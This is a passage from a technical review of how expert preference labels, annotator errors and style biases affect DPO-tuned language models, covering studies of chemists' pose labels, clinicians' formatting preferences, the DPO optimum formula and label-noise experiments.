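Srivastava and colleagues describe the chemists as performing near or below chance, but the below-chance result depends on counting "about the same" as an error. This makes the comparison with a coin flip unfair, because a coin always picks a side. When the chemists picked a side, they were at chance on the older structures and slightly above it on the newer ones, which is still a very poor result given how often they agreed.

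The formula that converts agreement into an error rate assumes that mistakes are independent. If the chemists' mistakes had been independent, 77% agreement would imply that each chemist was wrong about 13% of the time, and that when two of them agreed, they were right 98% of the time. Their actual accuracy when they picked a side was about 53% across both groups of structures. If the 77% refers to the same choices, two chemists who agreed were right only about 54% of the time, barely more often than one chemist alone.

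The chemists agreed largely because many of them relied on the same clue, the energy estimate (MM-GBSA). A lower value normally suggests a more stable and therefore more plausible pose, but on these pairs the pose with the lower value was the wrong one about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy was low when their written reasons relied on the energy estimate, and significantly higher when they mentioned the molecule's shape or its contacts with the protein. More chemists with the same training would probably have repeated the mistake, and a majority vote would have made the wrong labels look more certain.

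The energy estimate failed partly because of how the researchers chose the poses. Their software generated up to 120 for each pair of molecule and protein, and they kept the 25 with the best energy estimates, so every pose the chemists saw already looked stable. This explains why the estimate stopped being useful, but not fully why it favored worse poses. Srivastava and colleagues found that the estimate did help to rank the wider set, so the chemists' rule was sensible, but they applied it to a selection where it no longer worked.

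For the same reason, the result is weak evidence of how well chemists do in their ordinary work. Each pair contained one pose very close to the crystal structure and another that was somewhat or clearly further away, and all the poses came from one company's own software. The chemists did significantly better when the second pose was clearly further away. In routine work, they would also see many poor poses that the energy estimate correctly rules out, and they might know the protein well.

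However, each pair had a definite right answer, because the researchers had removed those with unclear crystal evidence or nearly identical poses. A simple classifier that learned from the older structures how to weigh the computed features reached 64% on the newer ones, and the best system, which added features from a language model, reached 74%. The classifier had the advantage of learning from pairs with known answers. Still, its score shows that the computed features contained useful information, and that the chemists' usual way of weighing it didn't suit these pairs.

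### When presentation sways the judge

The style of an answer can also mislead experts. To test this, Wu and colleagues estimated how clinicians' votes on MedArena depended on the general strength of the two models and on the length, headers, lists, bold text and citations in their answers. Bold text made an answer more likely to win, and lists made it less likely. The researchers' estimate implies that if two models were equally strong, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival would win about 65% of the time.

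Preferred answers were also longer, with a median of 4,386 characters versus 3,804 for the others. But length no longer had a clear effect once the analysis adjusted for the models' strength and the other features. Clinicians may have preferred models that wrote long answers for reasons other than length.

Wu and colleagues emphasise that adjusting for style hardly changed the ranking of the models. The adjusted and unadjusted scores had a correlation of 0.96, although the top model fell to third. This is reassuring for someone choosing a model, because a ranking averages over many votes. But preference tuning trains on individual votes, including any decided by bold text. Wu and colleagues also warn that clinicians may favour answers that are persuasive but wrong.

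Their analysis can't prove that bold text caused the votes, since the same answers may have been better organised in other ways. An experiment that changes only the style gives stronger evidence. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) came close to this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by instructing models of the time to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers then marked the errors. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the models made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

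The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. In a separate test, crowdworkers also marked answers that belonged to a different question as less factual, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the question. A bad general impression had apparently affected their judgement of accuracy.

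Neither the researchers who did the checking nor the crowdworkers were specialists in the subjects of the answers, and the researchers knew what the experiment was about. A cardiologist who knows the correct dose has less need to judge an answer by how confident it sounds. But expertise doesn't remove the problem, since the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* seem to have relied heavily on length. Experts are probably most vulnerable to style when a question is outside their speciality or when they don't have time to check the answer.

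### Checking labels against something other than opinion

Without crystal structures, the chemists' error would have gone unnoticed. Where such evidence is available, dataset builders can test their experts on pairs with known answers before relying on their labels. A hundred independent judgements would estimate an accuracy near 50% to within about ten percentage points, which is easily precise enough to distinguish guessing from the 87% accuracy that the chemists' agreement seemed to imply. The test pairs must resemble those in the dataset, because a test using only easy pairs would have hidden much of the chemists' error.

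Agreement is better evidence when annotators have everything they need to find the right answer. In *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), annotators classified the ways in which scientific papers misrepresent the work they cite, which they could check by reading that work. A machine-learning expert then reviewed labels on which two annotators had agreed, and confirmed 83.3% in one part of the dataset and 100% in the other. The samples were small, with 15 citations in the first part and 49 in the second before the researchers set aside disagreements. The expert was also just one more person, who could have made the same mistake as both annotators.

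Many specialist judgements can be checked only slowly or incompletely. A chemist who chooses one molecule over another may learn years later whether the chosen one made a good drug, but the rejected molecule may never be tested. A patient with infertility receives one treatment plan at a time, so a good result doesn't show that the alternative would have been worse. In both cases, the outcome can show that the preferred option was bad, but it seldom shows that the expert ranked the pair wrongly.

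There may be no way to check whether a label on a counselling reply is right. Rater B told Jafari and colleagues, "There's no blood test for a good response." Rater A noted that reassuring someone might feel supportive today and delay treatment for years. Even if researchers followed the users, they would struggle to trace an outcome to a single reply. They also can't assume that experts predict such outcomes well. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgements of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance.

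Without a direct check, researchers can still collect indirect evidence. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) applies three ideas from the theory of measurement to annotated datasets:

- Convergent validity: the labels should correlate with other sound measures of related qualities. Counsellors' preferences could be compared with clients' own ratings of feeling understood.
- Predictive validity: the labels should predict something relevant. Clients who receive the preferred kind of reply might be more likely to return or to seek further help.
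- Discriminant validity: the labels should not correlate too closely with things they aren't meant to measure, such as length or bold text.

The people interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* did not report checking discriminant validity, even though it is often the easiest of the three to test. MedArena's analysis of formatting is one such check, and it needed no new votes.

None of these checks can show whether an AI must always tell a distressed user that it is not a professional. Psychiatrists may agree on all the facts and still give different answers, because the question is partly about what such a system should be for. A label on such a question can be right only by a stated standard, which dataset builders have to choose. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to describe their clinical approach before they begin and publishing which approaches shaped the labels.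 A clinic using the tuned model could then see whether it was tuned on the judgments of someone like Rater A or someone like Rater C.

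## What does a model learn from the difference between two outputs?

DPO trains only on the outputs and their labels. If the preferred outputs in a dataset are both more accurate and longer than the rejected ones, the labels don't show which property the experts cared about, and the model can learn both. Pan and colleagues derived how much of each the model would learn under ideal conditions.

They consider a prompt $x$ for which the preferred outputs come from one distribution, $\pi_w$, and the rejected outputs from another, $\pi_l$. The two draws are independent, so the preferred output in a pair doesn't depend on the rejected one. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

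$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to sum to one. Training starts from the reference model's probabilities, raises those of outputs that are more common among the preferred than among the rejected, and lowers the others.

Pan and colleagues obtained this by setting the derivative of the loss to zero, but a shorter argument leads to the same place. Suppose that someone has to guess which of two outputs, $a$ and $b$, is the preferred one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is $a$ is

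$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b) + \pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\right).$$

DPO estimates the same probability by applying the logistic function to the difference between two implicit rewards, and its loss is lowest when the estimate is right. So each implicit reward must equal $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant. The implicit reward is also $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ by definition, and solving for $\pi_\theta$ gives the formula. The derivation does not require the experts' choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

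Independence is a fair assumption when the two outputs have different authors, as in PRMB, where a counsellor's reply is always the preferred one. The assumption fails when an expert chooses between two outputs from the same source, because whether a middling output is preferred depends on how good the other one is. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the optimum of DPO generally has no explicit formula, so the result of Pan and colleagues is only a guide for such data.

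### Correctness and bullet points

Suppose that β is 1 and that outputs differ only in whether they are correct and whether they use bullet points or plain paragraphs. These two features are independent, and the experts care only about correctness.

| Feature | Preferred outputs | Rejected outputs | Factor on the model's odds | Labels that this feature alone predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 60% | 6 | 65% |
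| Bulleted | 90% | 10% | 81 | 90% |

The odds of a feature are the share of outputs that have it divided by the share that don't. For correctness, the odds are 9 among the preferred outputs and 1.5 among the rejected ones, so DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by 6. For bullets, the odds are 9 and 1/9, so the factor is 81. If the reference model gave correct answers half the time and used bullets half the time, the tuned model would give correct answers 86% of the time and use bullets 99% of the time.

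The two features are equally common among the preferred outputs, but bullets get the larger factor because they are rare among the rejected ones. If 90% of the rejected outputs had also used bullets, the factor would be 1 and the model would use bullets as often as it did before tuning. Bullets are a shortcut feature here, a property that separates preferred from rejected outputs but isn't what the experts meant to teach.

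The last column of the table uses a formula from *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026). Someone who always guesses that the output with the feature was preferred, and tosses a coin when both or neither have it, is right with probability ½ plus half the difference between the two shares. Curci and colleagues were concerned with datasets in which one model writes every preferred output and another writes every rejected one. The two models' habits then help to predict the label throughout the dataset, and collecting more pairs doesn't reduce the problem. An average can also conceal these differences. If one model used more bullets than the other for questions about drugs and fewer for questions about diagnosis, the overall shares might match while the tuned model learned both habits.

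### Why training stops short of the ideal

At a β of 0.1, the exponent in the formula is 10, so the odds of a correct answer in the example would rise by a factor of 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. In real training the increase is far smaller, partly because developers stop early. Pan and colleagues, for example, made two passes through their data, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0000005.

DPO also gives a pair less weight as its margin grows. In the example, 36% of pairs rank a correct output above a wrong one, and 81% of those also rank a bulleted output above a plain one. Once the model favours bullets, most of the pairs that could teach correctness already have a positive margin and count for less. After a short run, the model could therefore have thoroughly learned to favour bullets but only partly learned to favour correct outputs.

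The formula also assumes unlimited pairs for each prompt and a model that can adjust the probability of every output separately. Real datasets have one or a few pairs per prompt, and a model uses the same weights to produce all its outputs, so it learns general tendencies. With so few outputs to compare, many different probability distributions can minimise the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives an extreme case in which a model minimises the loss by assigning the rejected output a probability of zero, even if it assigns only 0.1 to the preferred output and the other 0.9 to outputs that nobody has compared.

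### Three headers preferred to two

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show how much learning a general tendency can change a model's output. They asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to include bold section headers in its answers, and it wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. They then had the same model write answers with an exact number of headers, and trained it on 16,384 examples whose answers were meant to differ only in that number. A program could count the headers, so no person ranked the answers.

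| Training | Headers in preferred output | Headers in rejected output | Average headers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headers lowered the model's header count towards three. DPO on the same answers, paired with answers that had two, raised the count to 81, and in the example that Geng and colleagues print, nearly every word is a header. Reversing the pairs lowered the count, and pairs with equal numbers of headers barely changed it, so the increase came from the difference between the outputs and not from DPO itself.

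The density-ratio formula doesn't predict this. An ideal model trained on these pairs would favour answers with three headers over answers with two, but the pairs include no answers with 81. Pan and colleagues proved that DPO can't raise the probability of a good output that is missing from the pairs, but their proof also assumes that each output's probability can be adjusted separately. In a real network, the weights that favour three headers over two apparently also favour four over three.

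This is useful if more of the property is always better, but few properties that experts care about are like that. If clinicians chose the slightly more cautious answer in every pair, a model trained on those pairs might give answers far more cautious than any they had approved. Including pairs in which clinicians rejected the more cautious answer would give the model some evidence of how much caution is too much.

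### Evidence that the preferred output matters most

Builders can widen the quality gap by improving the preferred output or choosing a worse one to reject. Pan and colleagues tested which matters more, starting from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained with SFT but not preference tuning. They used a reward model to score outputs that various language models had written for the UltraFeedback dataset. They then built datasets from these outputs that differed in the average score of the preferred outputs, in the gap, or in both. The scores are negative, and higher is better. The last column gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers with those of a fixed baseline model and corrects for the advantage of longer answers. The starting model's win rate was 12.7%.

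| Preferred outputs | Average score | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better, wide gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| The same outputs, narrower gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| Worse, wide gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| Better, narrow gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| The same outputs, wider gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| Worse, narrow gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Improving the preferred outputs while holding the gap roughly constant added 8.7 points when the gap was wide and 7.1 when it was narrow. Widening the gap while holding the preferred outputs constant added only 1.4 and 0.8 points. Improving the preferred outputs still had the larger effect after adjusting for the different sizes of the score changes. Each point on the reward model's scale added 2.3 to 4.0 percentage points when it improved the preferred output, and 0.3 to 0.9 when it only widened the gap.

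The formula may explain why worse rejected outputs add so little. If an answer is already rare among the preferred outputs, its ratio is close to zero, and making the answer more common among the rejected outputs lowers the ratio only slightly. Pan and colleagues also ran a version of DPO that kept the preferred outputs fixed while the model kept generating new rejected ones. They proved that this is nearly the same as SFT on the preferred outputs when β is small, and the results were close, at 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for SFT. This would fit what Sencar and colleagues found in their project, where expert pairs added little once the model had trained on the experts' answers.

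He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, reached a similar conclusion with the same starting model. They used Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, to score the outputs from 0 to 9. Training on pairs whose preferred output scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher, averaged over several benchmarks, than training on pairs whose preferred output scored 6 or less, although the score gaps between the two outputs were similar. Moderate gaps of 2 or 3 worked best, with results 1.29 points higher than gaps of 1 and 5.42 points higher than gaps of 4 or more.

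He and colleagues also tested training pairs in which the source of an output reveals its label. In their standard mix, each pair contained one output from the model in training and one from another model, and either could be preferred. The model trained on this mix averaged 29.4 over three benchmarks. The average fell to 23.4 when the model's own outputs were always preferred, and to 15.9 when they were always rejected, which is below the 16.9 it scored before any preference tuning. They suspect that the model learned superficial signs of which model wrote each output. In the infertility study, where DPO made the diagnoses worse, the model's own answer was also the rejected output in every pair.

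Pan and colleagues also used the model's own outputs as the rejected ones, but got a good result. They kept replacing the rejected outputs as the model learned, while He and colleagues drew theirs once, before training. With a fixed set, DPO keeps pushing the model away from its original outputs after it has changed, which may be why only He and colleagues' model collapsed.

### Gains from weak outputs

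Geng and colleagues argue that a pair can be useful even if the model can already write something better than either output. They removed from UltraFeedback the outputs of models rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B, and tuned two Llama models on the rest. Before this tuning, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. SFT on the preferred outputs lowered that average to 56.1, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 64.5.

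Under the formula of Pan and colleagues, a model can improve by learning from preferred outputs that are less accurate than its own. Suppose a model is correct 70% of the time, the preferred outputs 60% and the rejected ones 40%. SFT on the preferred outputs would pull the model's accuracy towards 60%. DPO with a β of 1 would multiply its odds of being correct by 2.25, raising its accuracy to 84%. Faults that are equally common in the preferred and rejected outputs have a ratio of 1, so they don't affect the result.

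In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues tuned Tülu 3 8B SFT, the model that the other two teams used. In every pair, they labelled the output of a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, as preferred and that of a still smaller one, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, as rejected, without anyone ranking the outputs. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's output in 80.5% of pairs. Tuning raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 preference data, which used much stronger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgements, gave 63.0.

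Part of that gain could have come from better preferred outputs. Qwen 2.5 3B was roughly level with the Tülu model on average, at 57.5, but it scored 63.1 on a mathematics test where the Tülu model scored 31.2 before tuning and 42.6 after. The gain in following precise instructions is harder to explain that way, because the Tülu model rose from 71.3 to 78.6 while the Qwen model scored only 64.0.

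Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the claim for a simple classifier that learns from two imperfect teachers. Training moves the classifier towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, and the teachers' errors mostly cancel if they are unrelated to the classifier's own. A classifier with more than 2,000 adjustable parameters that is right 80% of the time would improve with at least 90% of possible teacher pairs in which one is right 70% of the time and the other 60%. The proof assumes that the teachers' errors are drawn at random, but two language models from one family may differ in systematic ways.

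In safety tests, for example, the Tülu model's average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after tuning on the Qwen pairs. The model that wrote the preferred outputs was easier to jailbreak than the one that wrote the rejected outputs, and Geng and colleagues think the tuned model learned this difference too. That can't be the whole explanation, because resistance also fell, to 82.0, after tuning on Llama pairs in which the more resistant model wrote the preferred outputs.

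Other teams have had mixed results with weak pairs:

- Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tuned an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model, preferred to those of a 3-billion-parameter one. It gained about as much in mathematics as from verified pairs by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, while SFT on the weaker preferred solutions hurt.
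- The developers of the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025) found that further SFT on outputs from Qwen3 32B made their model worse. Pairing those outputs with much poorer ones made them useful again.
- For *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), researchers preferred a 7-billion-parameter search model's outputs to those of its 3-billion-parameter sibling. Tuning a stronger model on these pairs lowered its score on one question-answering test by 1.3 points.
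- Curci and colleagues tried several pairs of models. Tuning a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on a dataset with many authors and a language model as judge raised its average by 4.8 points, but datasets with a single pair of authors lowered it by 0.1 on average. Using more authors recovered part of the difference, even without a judge.

Lee and colleagues also made pairs from one model's solutions to the same 3,500 problems, with every combination of right and wrong answers. The tuned model scored between 71.9% and 73.0% in mathematics, up from 71.1%, and it improved even when the preferred answer was wrong and the rejected one right. Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters as well as the answer. But if correct answers usually come with better reasoning, preferring wrong answers over right ones should have taught the model worse reasoning. Some of the gain probably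 came from DPO training itself, and chance may account for some of the rest because the differences are so small.

### How far the two findings agree

Pan and colleagues claim that the preferred output's quality matters most, and Geng and colleagues that the gap between the two outputs is enough, but their findings overlap a good deal. Even the weakest pairs that Pan and colleagues built from UltraFeedback raised the win rate from 12.7% to 21.3%. Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets from seven Qwen models of different sizes and had GPT-4o score samples of the outputs from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. They also improved with the quality of the preferred outputs until these were about as good as those of the model being tuned, after which further improvement added little.

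Pan and colleagues may have found that the gap had little effect because all their gaps were already past the point where the benefit levels off. Their narrowest gap averaged 1.34 on a reward model's scale, but nobody has matched that scale to GPT-4o's. Similarly, their worse preferred outputs may have been below the starting model's level, where both teams would expect quality to matter. This can't be checked because Pan and colleagues did not report how the reward model scored the starting model's answers.

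The studies also use different measures. The gains of 7.1 to 8.7 points come from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges open-ended answers. On the same study's tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, better preferred outputs added only 0.7 to 3.1 points, though that was still more than a wider gap added. Geng and colleagues averaged over tests that mostly have right answers. A reward model and a language-model judge may score the same kind of answer highly, so selecting preferred outputs with the reward model could raise the judge's scores more than it raises quality.

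On AlpacaEval 2, Pan and colleagues saw improvement right up to their best preferred outputs. When paired with the worst outputs available, the second-best group gave 30.9% and the best gave 36.5%. Geng and colleagues would expect little gain at that level, and this disagreement remains unresolved. They also found two datasets that made the model worse. Both paired preferred outputs from the largest Qwen model with rejected outputs from models that were nearly as strong. The probabilities of both outputs fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to avoid good answers. Curci and colleagues tuned several small models on outputs from larger ones, so something similar may have contributed to their poor results.

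Whether an answer is "good enough" therefore depends on the model being trained. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticises earlier work for treating quality as a property of the data alone. Answers well above one model's level may be below its successor's, so experts who keep using an old dataset would have to check whether its answers are still above the new model's level.

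### Writing good answers or ranking mediocre ones

These results suggest that experts can often rank mediocre outputs instead of writing excellent ones, provided that the better output in each pair is roughly as good as what the model already produces. Drawing the candidates from the model itself meets that condition almost automatically. The experts must also see a clear difference between the candidates, which is harder when both come from one model. Geng and colleagues tried preferring Llama 3.1 8B's own outputs to those of a related 3B model, and the average score rose by only 0.4 points.

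A model cannot learn from rankings what every candidate answer lacks. If none of the answers mentions that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy, comparing them does not teach the model to include the warning. An expert then has to write or correct an answer, as the scholars who worked with Sencar and colleagues did.

A drawback of expert-written answers is that authorship predicts which answer in a pair is preferred. In most pairs from the first assignment in Woodrow and colleagues' feedback project, a teaching assistant's comment ranked above a model's. A model tuned on such pairs can learn the assistants' writing style before it learns how they teach. If experts instead edit a model's answer and change only what is wrong, the style stays mostly the same in both answers. Geng and colleagues propose creating pairs by having people lightly edit weak outputs, but they did not test this.

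Experts who rank outputs should probably spend more time finding the best candidate than the worst. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the best of several outputs worked about equally well whether it was paired with the worst or a random one. Drawing more candidates improves the best answer available to the expert, and so does a better prompt, according to *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026).

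These results all come from general-purpose tests in which a reward model, a language model or a rule based on model size ranked the outputs instead of an expert. Geng and colleagues say they did not evaluate specialised uses such as scientific writing. In a field where the model starts out weak, its outputs may be too poor to rank usefully, and answers written by experts would then be more useful than these experiments imply.

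## What do wrong labels do to the tuned model?

Any expert dataset has some labels that mark the worse output as better, perhaps 7% to 18% of them, judging by how often experts agree. The damage to the tuned model depends on how many errors there are and whether they are random or systematic. Random errors, such as clicking the wrong button, are equally likely on every pair, while systematic errors depend on some property of the outputs, as when clinicians favour a worse answer because it has more bold text. Experts with the same training and habits are likely to make systematic errors.

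### Random errors weaken a preference

Suppose that output A is truly better than output B, and that many experts label this pair, each choosing B by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. DPO's average loss is lowest when A's predicted chance of winning, $\sigma(\hat r_A - \hat r_B)$, equals the share of labels that favour A, which is $1-\varepsilon$. Solving for the difference gives

$$\hat r_A - \hat r_B = \log \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

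The table gives this difference for several flip rates, along with the factor by which an ideal model would raise the odds of A over B compared with the reference model.

| Flip rate | Fitted score difference | Factor on the odds, β = 0.5 | Factor on the odds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 81 | 3.5 billion |
| 20% | 1.39 | 16 | 1 million |
| 30% | 0.85 | 5.4 | 4,800 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 2.3 | 58 |
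| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without wrong labels, the difference would grow without limit. Wrong labels cap it because DPO gives more weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model's ranking. At a difference of 2.20, each correct label has a weight of 0.1 and each wrong one a weight of 0.9. If 10 out of 100 labels are wrong, the 90 correct labels have a total weight of 9, and so do the 10 wrong ones. The two groups push the difference in opposite directions with equal weight, so it stops growing.

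As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, correct labels outnumber wrong ones and the model still learns to favour the output experts prefer, only less strongly. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved a more general version for pairs on which careful experts would sometimes differ. Flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random multiplies the distance between each preference and 50% by $1-2\varepsilon$. With 20% of labels flipped, an output that experts would choose 80% of the time appears to win 68% of the time, so it remains the favourite.

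### Limited data

Real training runs stop long before the odds rise a million-fold, so at a β of 0.1 the cap alone should rarely matter. Random errors do more harm than the formula implies, because it applies to unlimited labels for each pair and most datasets have only one. The model has to learn each point, such as whether to warn about a drug interaction, from the different pairs that bear on it, so rare topics would suffer first. If a thousand pairs bear on a point, correct labels will almost certainly outnumber wrong ones even at a flip rate of 40%. If only nine do, the chance that wrong labels outnumber correct ones is 0.1% at a flip rate of 10%, 2% at 20% and 27% at 40%.

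Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) simulated the effect of wrong labels in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, using a simple model that scores each output by a weighted sum of its features. The direction of the weights, meaning their relative sizes, describes how the model trades one feature against another. With unlimited data and evenly spread features, randomly flipping labels would shrink the weights without changing their direction. In simulations with limited data, the angular error in direction averaged 0.38 over flip rates from 10% to 40%, compared with 0.15 for correct labels.

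Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran an early controlled test with language models on two tasks, summarising online posts and answering in a dialogue. A small model with 770 million parameters, which had already gone through SFT, wrote eight outputs for each prompt, and the researchers grouped these into four pairs. A larger reward model, trained on human preferences, supplied the correct labels, so a label was correct by definition if it matched that model's scores. The researchers then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, tuned the small model with DPO, and used the same reward model to compare its outputs with those of the SFT model.

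At flip rates below 30%, adding ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the tuned model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The model still won more than half of the comparisons at a flip rate of 45%, but lost more than half at 50%.

The formula doesn't predict this pattern, because the fitted score difference falls fastest at low flip rates. But a win rate only counts how often one model's output beats the other's, so a model that already favours better outputs gains little from favouring them more strongly. Near 50%, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by so little that chance can outweigh the difference. At exactly 50%, an ideal model would learn nothing and tie with the SFT model. The real model did worse, probably because a limited set of random labels still pushed it in arbitrary directions, away from what SFT had taught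 it.

Luo and colleagues found a similar decline with a newer model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback. They used a reward model to compare versions tuned on partly flipped labels with one tuned on the original labels. The win rate of the versions tuned on flipped labels was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

Experiments that flip labels at random start with labels that already contain errors, so the reported flip rate is lower than the true share of wrong labels. If 20% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, flipping a random 30% raises the total to 38% rather than 50%, because some of the flips correct a mistake. Gao and colleagues cite estimates that 19% to 37% of human choices in one chatbot benchmark are wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) reports the effect of reversing the human labels that a model disagreed with, which made up 25% of one general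 dataset and 20% of another. DPO gave better results with the reversed labels on both datasets, so the reversals apparently corrected more errors than they introduced.

### Repeated passes

Training several times on the same pairs can increase the harm, because flipped pairs influence training more as the model learns the right answers. On the first pass, the model mostly learns patterns that recur across many pairs, but on later passes it can lower its loss by memorising the wording of the outputs in the flipped pairs.

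Liang and colleagues tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Llama 2, on post summaries with 20% or 40% of labels flipped. Models trained with DPO generally did worse after the second and third passes than after the first. With 20% of labels flipped, Mistral's win rate against reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 56.8% after one pass to 48.6% after three. The losses on flipped and correct pairs also became more alike during training, as one would expect if the model was learning the wrong labels too.

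Flipping 40% of the labels lowered the two models' win rates by 13 and 22 points on summaries, but by only 4 to 8 points on two dialogue datasets. Liang and colleagues suggest that summarising is more sensitive to errors because it is a more objective task. If so, wrong labels might do more harm in fields with definite right answers than in open-ended conversation. But the win rates for summaries were measured against reference summaries, and those for dialogue against an old OpenAI model's outputs, so the losses aren't directly comparable.

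### Systematic errors teach a rule

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of label error: errors equally likely on every pair, errors more likely on pairs with similar scores, and errors caused by adding random inaccuracies to the scores. All three did about the same harm when the same share of labels was wrong, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the error rate matters rather than the type. This conclusion doesn't extend to errors that consistently favour a property of the text, such as its length, which they didn't test.

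In a hypothetical dataset, the longer output is truly better in half of the pairs. If annotators flip 20% of the labels at random, the longer output is still labelled better half the time, so length doesn't predict the label. If all of the flips instead fall on pairs in which the longer output was better, the shorter output is labelled better 70% of the time. In both cases, 80% of the labels are correct, but in the second, a model can predict 70% of the labels by always favouring the shorter output. That rule is much easier to learn than the difference between a sound diagnosis and a poor one.

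In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random label flips with flips that favour shorter outputs. They tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on a general dialogue dataset with each kind of flip. The table gives the share of test pairs that the tuned model's implicit rewards ranked correctly. It covers plain DPO and Dr. DPO, a variant that gives less weight to pairs with a high loss because their labels are more likely to be wrong.

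| Flip rate | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered DPO's score by 1 point, while flipping 10% by length lowered it by almost 12. Dr. DPO performed well with random flips, but once 20% or more of the labels were flipped by length, it did worse than both plain DPO and chance. This is probably because a high loss no longer indicates a wrong label. Once a model has learned to favour shorter outputs, the flipped pairs fit that rule and have a low loss. The correct pairs in which the longer output is better have a high loss, so Dr. DPO would give less weight to the pairs that could correct the model.

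Cho and colleagues give one figure for each setting, and DPO's rise from 51.7% to 54.3% as the length-dependent flips doubled suggests some chance variation. But chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between the two kinds of flips for Dr. DPO at 20%. The experiment measured only how the models ranked existing outputs, not what they wrote.

Luo and colleagues show that even a minority of labelling errors can turn a model towards the wrong criterion if the errors fall where two criteria conflict. For example, experts who mean to judge accuracy might choose the longer answer whenever the more accurate one is shorter. Their labels would then match those of someone who judged by length alone, and collecting more pairs would only teach the model the length rule more precisely. In the simulations, label flips tied to an irrelevant feature produced an average error in direction of 0.59,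 compared with 0.38 for random flips. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also covers errors whose likelihood depends on the pair, and DPO was one of the two most fragile methods in its experiments.

### Two tests in medical imaging

Few researchers have tested the effect of wrong preference labels in a specialised field. Two studies from 2026 did so with medical images, but neither used expert-ranked pairs.

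Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) measured how often radiologists leave findings out of their reports in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*. They had two radiologists review chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, and counted a finding as present if either radiologist thought it definitely or probably was. The original reports omitted 11% of pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs), 38% of cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and 44% of enlarged hearts. The samples were small, with 32 enlarged hearts, and requiring both radiologists to agree might have given different rates.

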